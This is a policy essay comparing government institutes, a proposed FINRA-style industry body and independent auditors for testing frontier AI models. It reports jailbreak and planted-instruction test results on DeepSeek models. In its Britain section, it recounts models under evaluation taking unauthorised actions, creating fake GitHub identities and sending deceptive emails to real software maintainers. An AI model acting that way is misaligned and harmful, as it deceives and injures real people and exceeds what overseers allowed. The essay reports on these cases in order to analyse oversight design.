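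This episode shows that a state can restrict a frontier model within days, which no standards committee or auditor could do. But the main reason to put testing and authority in the same government is so that the tests inform the decisions, and here the people with authority apparently took little notice of the testers.

### Public assessments of Chinese models

The centre's best-known publications are about Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. It can test these models without an agreement with their developers, and outsiders can repeat the tests.

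CAISI published the first such assessment in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. One test used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request that gets round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In another test, agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

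These results are useful to a company deciding whether to put DeepSeek into its products. They are less useful for judging what a determined attacker could do with it, because the attacker would strip the safeguards out first. To judge that danger, a tester has to measure how much the model adds to an attacker's abilities when it has no safeguards.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and then GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, also appears in CAISI's updates. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a complete working attack. The assessment reports success rates with 95% confidence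 intervals, which help readers see when a difference between two models could be due to chance.

In 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested an American model before its release and announced the work. Since the institute was renamed a centre in 2025, every model named in its list of updates has been Chinese. People outside government can therefore read its assessment of DeepSeek, but they depend largely on what Anthropic and OpenAI choose to publish about their own models.

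Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), released on 30 June, praises the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. The Kimi K3 assessment came out on 23 July, so the pause did not stop publication for long, at least for a foreign model.

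### The executive order of June 2026

Order 14409, dated 2 June 2026, covers voluntary government access to models before release. Its text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI.

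Within 60 days, these agencies had to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", with the NSA's director making the determination after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. That release may come well before the public one.

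All of this is voluntary. The order rules out using the section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order's threshold concerns only hacking. As written, the order would not cover a model that would greatly help a novice in a biology laboratory but is mediocre at breaking into computers, however dangerous the model was.

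The framework that officials built on the order may be broader, but few people can check. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished it by the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term, and that it excludes open models. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses them. Several officials from across the administration, rather than one office, carry out the review.

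CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September. More than two dozen AI safety advocates from left and right have asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain records, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Nolan (2026) found in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers worry customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

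There is good reason to keep test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers, and some questions would teach people how to hack. Those concerns do not apply to the definition of a covered model or the steps of the review. A technical standard is meant for common and repeated use, but a company that took no part in the discussions cannot use this one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has concluded that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". She is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put it there.

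### Attempts to legislate

Senators from both parties spent much of September 2026 negotiating a stronger law. Their draft would have imposed a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. They discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and the draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

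The case for government institutes needs this arrangement because it connects a finding to a decision. But it came with an override of state laws, which many supporters of federal rules thought was too much to give up. In their letter to the Senate, ARI and its allies asked Congress to set a minimum and let the states go further. Progressives also wanted more from the federal government. Semafor reported that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, called for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

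*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. On 1 October, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had also blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, who promised to keep pushing it.

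An older Senate bill shows what mandatory testing could look like. Under S. 2938, which Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The amount of computation is easy to establish, so a company would know in advance whether the law applied to it. But computation is a crude measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable systems with the same amount.

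Other proposals would strengthen the existing centre. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell that would authorise the centre to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks. In the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act would put the centre's current functions into law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer also describes a more ambitious draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, under which the centre would license and oversee private auditors of AI models. Large developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations.

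*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a much larger "CAISI+" with specialist staff and its own high-security computing. OpenAI, by contrast, suggested to the White House in March 2025 that a reworked institute could be companies' single "front door" to the federal government, within a voluntary partnership that would also relieve them of state AI laws. That would make the institute a stronger coordinator but no more able to act against a company that ignored a bad result.

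### Britain and the European Union

AISI has no statutory powers either, as the Commons committee stressed, but it seems to have more influence over developers than its American counterpart, CAISI. Transformer points out that OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that CAISI found. This is imperfect evidence, since companies write these documents and CAISI may report more of its findings in private. Still, it suggests that a well-staffed institute can get developers to change a product without the power to force them, because they would rather fix a flaw before release than have it reported afterwards.

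AISI is also better connected to the rest of its government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In Washington, by contrast, officials could go through the whole dispute over Anthropic's models with little involvement from their own testers.

AISI is skilled and well connected, but it still had an embarrassing accident during its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real software. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch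 such behaviour earlier. Any outside tester that receives a frontier model without safeguards will run the same risk, whether or not it is part of a government.

The EU has gone furthest in giving a public body legal power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. For these evaluations it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or have the model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine developers, including for refusing access, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

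Even so, a developer can release a model without the AI Office's permission. The office also lacks some of what makes the American and British testers valuable, because national security remains the responsibility of the member states and the EU has no equivalent of the NSA to write its test questions. It has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to tell how well it can test a frontier model against a developer's wishes.

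### Who controls the institute

The most damaging objection to government institutes is that politicians control them. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Fall was appointed to succeed him. Fall resigned after three months and was, by SAN's count, the third testing chief to leave in about a year. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of a web page about the new testing agreements without explaining why, and the order to pause public reports came in June. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that weakened agencies, contradictory policy and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

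Besides causing turnover, politics can make the centre's results harder to trust. Burns lost his job partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. If CAISSI now published a bad result for an Anthropic model, many readers would wonder whether it reflected the model's performance or the government's quarrel with the company, and the centre's scientists could do little to reassure them.

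The traditional American remedy is an independent commission whose members the President may dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. CAISSI's director never had that protection, and Congress can no longer count on it for a new AI agency since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court's June 2026 case about the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member.

Supporters of public testing have a partial answer, which is to protect the centre's work by law rather than its director. Congress could pass a law requiring the centre to test certain models, use methods it has published, and release a summary of each result by a fixed date. A President could still replace the director, but the next one would have the same duties, and a court could enforce them. Writing only CAISSI's present functions into law would achieve less, because officials could still keep the results private.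 The European Commission is also a political body, but a developer can challenge its decisions before the EU's Court of Justice. Budd's letter suggests that a politically controlled institute has defenders, even in the President's own party, if its work is useful.

Critics also complain that the institutes have narrowed their work to national security. CAISI's list mentions hacking, biology and chemical weapons, but not discrimination, harm to children or people losing control of an AI system. AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. For the worst hazards, the narrowing matters less than it seems to, because biology is on the list and secret knowledge helps most on the listed subjects. Leaving out loss of control is harder to defend after a summer in which models under test attacked real organisations. Other organisations will need to test for the remaining harms,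 and the standards organisations already have a head start on software for hiring or credit.

The remaining problem is that the institutes depend on the companies' goodwill. American and British testers see a model before release because its developer lets them, and a developer that expected a bad result could send the model late or not at all. Defenders reply that goodwill has given testers a lot, including models without safeguards and access to unreleased systems, and that developers might be less open with an institute that could punish them. This is plausible for companies that want the help, but voluntary access offers no protection against a company that doesn't, and a safety standard has to work for that company too. A legal right of access with a penalty for refusal, as in the EU, would set a minimum for every developer and leave willing ones free to share more.

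## The case for an industry-funded body under government supervision

Government institutes depend on legislatures for their budgets, and their directors can lose their jobs in a political quarrel. A self-regulatory organisation, funded by its industry and supervised by a public regulator, is meant to avoid both problems. Hassabis proposed one for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026). He based it on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms.

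### What Hassabis proposed

The United States would set up the new Standards Body, whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said that independent members would hold a majority and would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Industry and government would also have seats. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to attract world-class researchers and pay for a great deal of computing.

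The body would first decide which models to examine by choosing a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that met certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, secure their systems, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. Unlike the computing limit in the Senate's 2025 bill, this definition depends on what a model can do, but a company would learn a model's benchmark scores only once it had a version to test.

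Developers would share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would write the assessment protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests relevant to national security, covering cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk subjects. For agents, testers would also look for deception and attempts to bypass safeguards, and check whether people can read the model's reasoning. After release, the developer would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities.

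Thirty days is short for some of this work. The laboratory trial of novices described earlier took eight weeks, not counting the time to recruit participants and analyse the results. For the pathogen requirement, the body would have to rely on quicker tests that stand in for an uplift study, or get access to an earlier version of the model months in advance.

Hassabis wants the body to update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and replace any on which models already score near the maximum. Developers would help write the early tests. Later, the body would build its own and keep them hidden from developers.

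Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before being deployed in the American market. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide when the protocol had met this standard. He also gives no pass mark for any test, although a body that can block a release needs one. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs.

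Hassabis writes that the race between companies and between countries drives progress, but that "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology". He thinks artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, is probably only a few years away, and that researchers can deal with the technical risks if they have enough time. Because the stakes are high and even experts disagree about what will happen, he calls for "cautious optimism", by which he means encouraging innovation while rewarding responsible behaviour.

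A more immediate reason was the government's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, which he told Axios had been "a bit of a wake-up call". Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release without any established procedure. A standing body with published rules would at least tell a company what it had to do.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit company whose authority comes from a statute. In 1938 Congress amended the Securities Exchange Act so that associations of brokers could register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, and discipline their own members. One such association, the NASD, merged in 2007 with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA. With narrow exceptions, a firm that wants to trade securities with the American public must register with the SEC and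 join FINRA, which has about 3,000 member firms.

FINRA's members fund it through an annual charge based on their revenue, fees for each employee who deals in securities, and a small fee on trades. This gives FINRA a budget of more than $1 billion a year without a vote in Congress, and it can pay its staff more than most federal agencies can.

Its board has more public governors than industry governors, and the public governors are not allowed to have material business ties to the industry. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Small firms hold three of those seven seats, mid-sized firms one and large firms three, so the biggest banks can't fill them all.

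FINRA's examiners visit each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. They check whether the firm holds enough capital, keeps proper records and sells customers suitable products. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, but its rules require firms and their employees to hand over documents and answer questions. Anyone who refuses can be barred from the industry, so FINRA usually doesn't need a subpoena.

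If examiners find a violation, FINRA's enforcement staff can settle with the firm or bring a complaint before a hearing panel, usually a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

The SEC supervises all of this. FINRA must submit nearly every rule change for public comment and SEC approval. The SEC also inspects FINRA, can amend its rules, and can suspend or revoke its registration. FINRA is therefore much less independent of government than the term "self-regulation" suggests.

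### Which features would carry over

The levy would transfer best to AI. AI developers have far more money than any government institute, so a compulsory charge based on their revenue or computing would let the body compete with them for staff. A levy would also be safer than letting each developer choose and pay its own tester, because a developer could not punish a bad result by taking its business elsewhere. A public majority on the board and reserved seats for small companies would be easy to copy too.

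Compulsory membership would require an act of Congress. A President can invite companies to join a body and can direct agencies to work with it, but Hassabis's final stage would bar companies from selling a product until a private organisation had approved it. American courts allow a private body to hold such power only if a government agency keeps control over it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If a Standards Body blocked a model, it would probably face the same argument that the supervising agency must review the decision first, and that review could take much longer than 30 days.

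Choosing the supervisor would also be difficult, because an agency that relied on the Standards Body for its knowledge of AI could hardly tell when the body was wrong. The SEC can judge FINRA's work because its staff understand brokerage, but it has no comparable group who know how to test a frontier model. CAISI has some people who do, but it is small and has had little power.

The number of members also affects whether the body can credibly threaten expulsion. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 brokerages with little effect on the market. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, and each would pay a large share of the levy. Expelling one might disrupt hospitals, banks and government departments that use its models, so the threat would be hard to believe. The body could more credibly threaten to hold back a particular model or restrict who may use it.

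FINRA's examiners also have an easier job than the Standards Body's would. They compare a firm's behaviour with rules that regulators have refined for decades, and many of their cases start with customer complaints. The Standards Body would have to find abilities that a model's developer may not know about. Complaints would be a poor source of evidence, because someone who falls ill in an epidemic is unlikely to know that a chatbot helped to start it.

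Finance offers a more encouraging precedent for the proposed slowdown. Companies that agree to delay products may violate antitrust law, but American courts have sometimes held that securities law displaces antitrust law where the SEC actively supervises what firms do together. Congress could similarly protect AI developers that agree to a slowdown approved by a public agency. Without that protection, a developer that wanted to slow down would have to do so alone or rely on its lawyers' judgment that coordinating with others was legal.

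A case from finance also shows why it matters who sits on the body's board. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market rarely quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The NASD owned the market and was supposed to police the dealers. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to police them, and the NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better oversight and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board.

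Supporters of self-regulation can fairly point out that the supervisor stepped in and the organisation changed. But it took outsiders to spot the problem, which they could do because the prices were public. Hassabis wants developers to publish technical details of their models, but he does not commit the Standards Body to publishing its test results. If it kept them private, outsiders would have no equivalent of the Nasdaq quotes to study and could not tell whether the body was lenient with its largest funders.

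### From the Treasury plan to the Clayton task force

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to the report, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Wall Street firms, which were worried about cyberattacks, would join AI companies in setting safety standards. The report left open which tests the regulator would require, who would fund it, and what the SEC would do.

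The idea had unusually broad support in the industry. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's version. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wanted binding rules but preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March, disliked the direction of the debate and blamed the success of a new Chinese model partly on Americans pushing for government approval of AI.

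By August, officials had circulated a draft executive order within the administration. It called for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of state-of-the-art models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the draft had stalled.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) instead signed the much weaker White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

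*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control set out in the two-page text. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not break into other people's systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check it again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

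This is a reasonable outline of how a company might govern itself, but like a management standard, the accord sets no limit on what a model may do. For the pathogen requirement, a developer could install all four layers, learn from its auditor that the model gives novices substantial help, and still leave the decision about release to its own directors, who could release the model without breaking any rule of the accord.

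Nobody enforces the accord either, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories accepted that turning the accord's steps into law might make sense over time, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Like FINRA, the accord has the industry's participation, but it lacks a statute, a levy, examiners and a government supervisor like the SEC.

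On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC. The task force's vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. The group is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

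The Super Intelligence Force's charter requires plans for responding to threats from AI while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture". *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) also reports that Sacks will advise the group and that Clayton had rejected a coordinated slowdown in a television interview a few days earlier. If that remains his view, Hassabis will have trouble getting the slowdown part of his plan adopted.

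The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's science advisers and did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Michael is to build a system through which developers report breaches and other incidents. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate corrections, but did not state a penalty.

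Others are trying to influence the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the policy group that had asked the Senate for binding standards, proposed in October that developers be required to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). In September, Gadinis (2026) argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls.

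Hassabis hoped the new body would be operating before the end of 2026, but as of early December the United States still has no government-supervised body. The 120 days run out on 12 February 2027. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to start a standards authority without government oversight. It could produce useful tests sooner than Congress would, but the companies would choose the rules and the people who apply them, and nobody would have the SEC's power to reject a rule that favored them too much.

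### Five questions about the design

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable, but they think the choice of institution matters less than five design problems that Hassabis left open. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

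The most familiar concern is independence. They compare an industry-funded body to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated. FINRA's answer is to have a public majority on its board, but they warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' interests shift and the board slowly moves away from public priorities.

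The need for secrecy in AI testing has no real counterpart in brokerage regulation. A FINRA examiner may learn something embarrassing about a bank, while a tester of frontier models may learn how to attack a power grid. The testing body would also be a prime target for foreign spies because it would have early access to every leading model. If it classifies too much, it would be operating like an intelligence agency without the same protections. But the country may first learn about a model's dangerous abilities from an adversary if the body avoids testing for them.

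Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that the EU, the UK, South Korea or Japan would accept an American body funded by American companies, or that the public would trust one that never looked at jobs, privacy or inequality. They point out that companies now decide whether testers can see their models, and grant access one release at a time under non-disclosure agreements. Most people with the skills to test the models also work in the private sector. Their last concern is measurement, because benchmarks saturate, evaluators often don't report uncertainty, and a certificate describes a model at one moment, though the model may soon change.

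Their main remedy is to split the body's work into three parts, each with its own structure and funding. People paid entirely from outside the industry would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". The industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. They suggest pairing RAND, which can do classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

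The separation would protect the decision about how much uplift is acceptable, where a company's money could do the most harm. A developer would gain much more from influencing that threshold than from influencing the software that runs the test. The separation would also keep most of the main advantage of Hassabis's proposal, since computing and shared tools account for much of the cost.

But the people writing the specifications would still need to work closely with the evaluators, even if different funders paid them. "Neutral" funding is also scarce. It would have to come from governments, whose motives Nguyen and colleagues partly distrust, or from philanthropists, whose ties to some evaluators have already drawn criticism.

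Their other recommendations would fit either a single body or a divided one. Companies should sign agreements for several years that tie their funding to access, including to models they use only internally, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. A small group with security clearances should pass on what the government knows about threats but should not write the tests. Allied governments and public interest groups should have seats from the start. Because the science is immature, the body should certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and describe its early results as provisional.

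That last piece of advice conflicts with Hassabis's timetable. He wants to require models to pass before release as soon as the protocol works. If the results are only provisional, companies will have a good argument in court when their models fail, and will advertise more confidence than the results justify when they pass. A sensible compromise would be to make access and testing compulsory first, and let the body block a release only when a model fails a test that has proved reliable.

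### Small developers and open models

Many people suspect that large AI companies like such regulation because smaller rivals could not afford it. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for a compliance department and withstand a month's delay, whereas a start-up may run out of money. Established developers would also have seats on the board that decides which models need review. The task force's charter bans "regulatory capture", which suggests that the administration takes the danger of capture seriously, or wants to appear to.

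Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. He also wants representatives of open-source developers on the board. The exemption would work for most small companies today. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on somebody else's model, for example, trains nothing near the frontier, so it would not have to give the body any money or time.

The review threshold is hard to set when the best models keep improving. Suppose the best models score 75 on a biology benchmark and the body reviews anything above 70. A year later the best models score 90, and the body raises the threshold to 85. A small developer then releases a model that scores 75. It is exempt, even though it could help a novice as much as the models the body chose to review a year earlier. If the body instead leaves the threshold at 70, the public keeps its protection, but each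 year more small developers and universities will have models that need review.

Hassabis himself expects this to happen quickly. He told Axios that within 18 months today's cyber capabilities, along with much graver biological and nuclear threats, could be in open-source models that no government controls. The exemption protects small developers as long as its threshold rises with the best models, but protecting the public requires a threshold fixed at the level where models become dangerous. The proposal mentions updating the benchmarks to keep pace with AI, which leaves the board to choose between the two.

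The framework would cover open and closed frontier models from any country, but it would be harder to enforce on open ones. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or make their owners install a fix, so the duty to repair vulnerabilities after release would do little for copies already downloaded. A Chinese developer could also publish a model's weights without submitting the model to the body. The body could stop American cloud companies from offering that model, but it could not stop a determined person from downloading it. American open-source developers would therefore have to follow rules that some foreign competitors could avoid.

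Even an exempt company might suffer if customers treated the body's approval as a mark of quality. Hassabis sees the status of Frontier Lab as "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". A hospital choosing between two models may well prefer the one that an official body has tested, even if the other is too weak to be dangerous. Smaller developers worry that the White House's voluntary framework could have the same effect.

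The body could keep a fixed threshold for each serious hazard and use the industry levy to test small developers' models free of charge. A short automated check could clear the harmless ones. Large companies would then be paying for their smaller rivals' tests, so they would have less to gain from making the tests expensive.

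## The case for independent auditors

A government institute or a FINRA for AI would make one organisation responsible for testing, and everyone would depend on it staying competent and honest. Advocates of independent auditors want several private organisations to check developers against a standard that neither the developers nor the government wrote.

With several auditors, a public authority can bar a bad one while the others keep testing. An auditor that finds a better way to draw out a model's hidden abilities can make money from it, which gives investors a reason to fund the research. Private firms can offer better salaries than most governments and can hire specialists for a single job, such as virologists for the pathogen requirement. A firm that audits several developers can check each one for mistakes it has found at the others.

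Private auditors are also further from politics. A president can't dismiss the head of an auditing firm, but every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since *Trump v. Slaughter*, says Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private auditing keeps any single institution from gaining too much power over AI oversight. They still want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit them and punish negligence. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, has founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote such audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

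### Regulatory markets

Much of this thinking goes back to Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who released the first version of their proposal in December 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) starts from two problems. Governments are slow to turn broad goals into technical requirements. Industry bodies have the technical skill, but they end up making value judgements that nobody elected them to make.

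Under their proposal, a government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that devise their own methods and can show that those methods achieve it. Every company in the field must hire one of these regulators. Companies can switch regulators to get a lower price or a more efficient service, but in theory they can't switch to get more lenient treatment, because a regulator that fails to deliver the outcome loses its licence.

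One of their examples is close to the pathogen requirement. In it, the government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts decides which companies qualify by asking whether their work "warrants high confidence" that a model would not help non-state actors produce biological weapons. At first the experts use their own judgement of what "high confidence" means, and they add more specific requirements as they gain experience.

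Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail if an industry has only two or three companies to regulate. Private regulators may also help their clients cheat, so the government needs enough money and expertise to catch them. Hadfield and Clark cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed years of underfunded federal oversight. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of such a market, also raises the possibility that AI companies will buy the start-ups that are supposed to regulate them.

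The proposal works best where failures are frequent enough to measure. A government that licenses regulators of self-driving cars can compare the accident rates of the companies they oversee. But it can't compare regulators of frontier models by how many epidemics those models help cause, since a lenient regulator and a strict one could both have a perfect record for years. It would have to judge their methods directly, which requires the scarce expertise it hoped the private sector would provide.

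### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" can mean a few weeks of testing or a permanent presence inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit know how much to rely on it. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | Cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to draw out |
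| 2. Moderate | Months | Parts of the inner workings of key systems, safety documents, records of decisions, and staff | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All models and training data, all relevant staff, and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

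For the pathogen requirement, a level 1 auditor could switch off the safeguards, run biology tests, and report that it found no sign of substantial help. A level 2 auditor could also repeat some of the company's tests, confirm that customers are using the model it examined, and check whether managers followed their own rules when they released it. An auditor would need level 3 to say much about models the company had never disclosed.

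In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 audits for all frontier developers and level 2 audits as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered the two higher levels not yet possible. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits.

Supporters of independent audits want auditors to examine the whole company. A developer's main chatbot may have good safeguards while a version built for one customer has weak ones, or while staff use a more dangerous model internally. An auditor who tested only the main chatbot could write an accurate report that gave readers a false picture of the company.

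An assurance level indicates how likely a finding is to be correct, but not whether the risk is acceptable. A level 4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a model doubles a novice's chance of success in the laboratory, and people could still disagree about whether the developer should release it.

### What SB 813 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

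The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a type of AI auditor called an independent verification organisation (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply.

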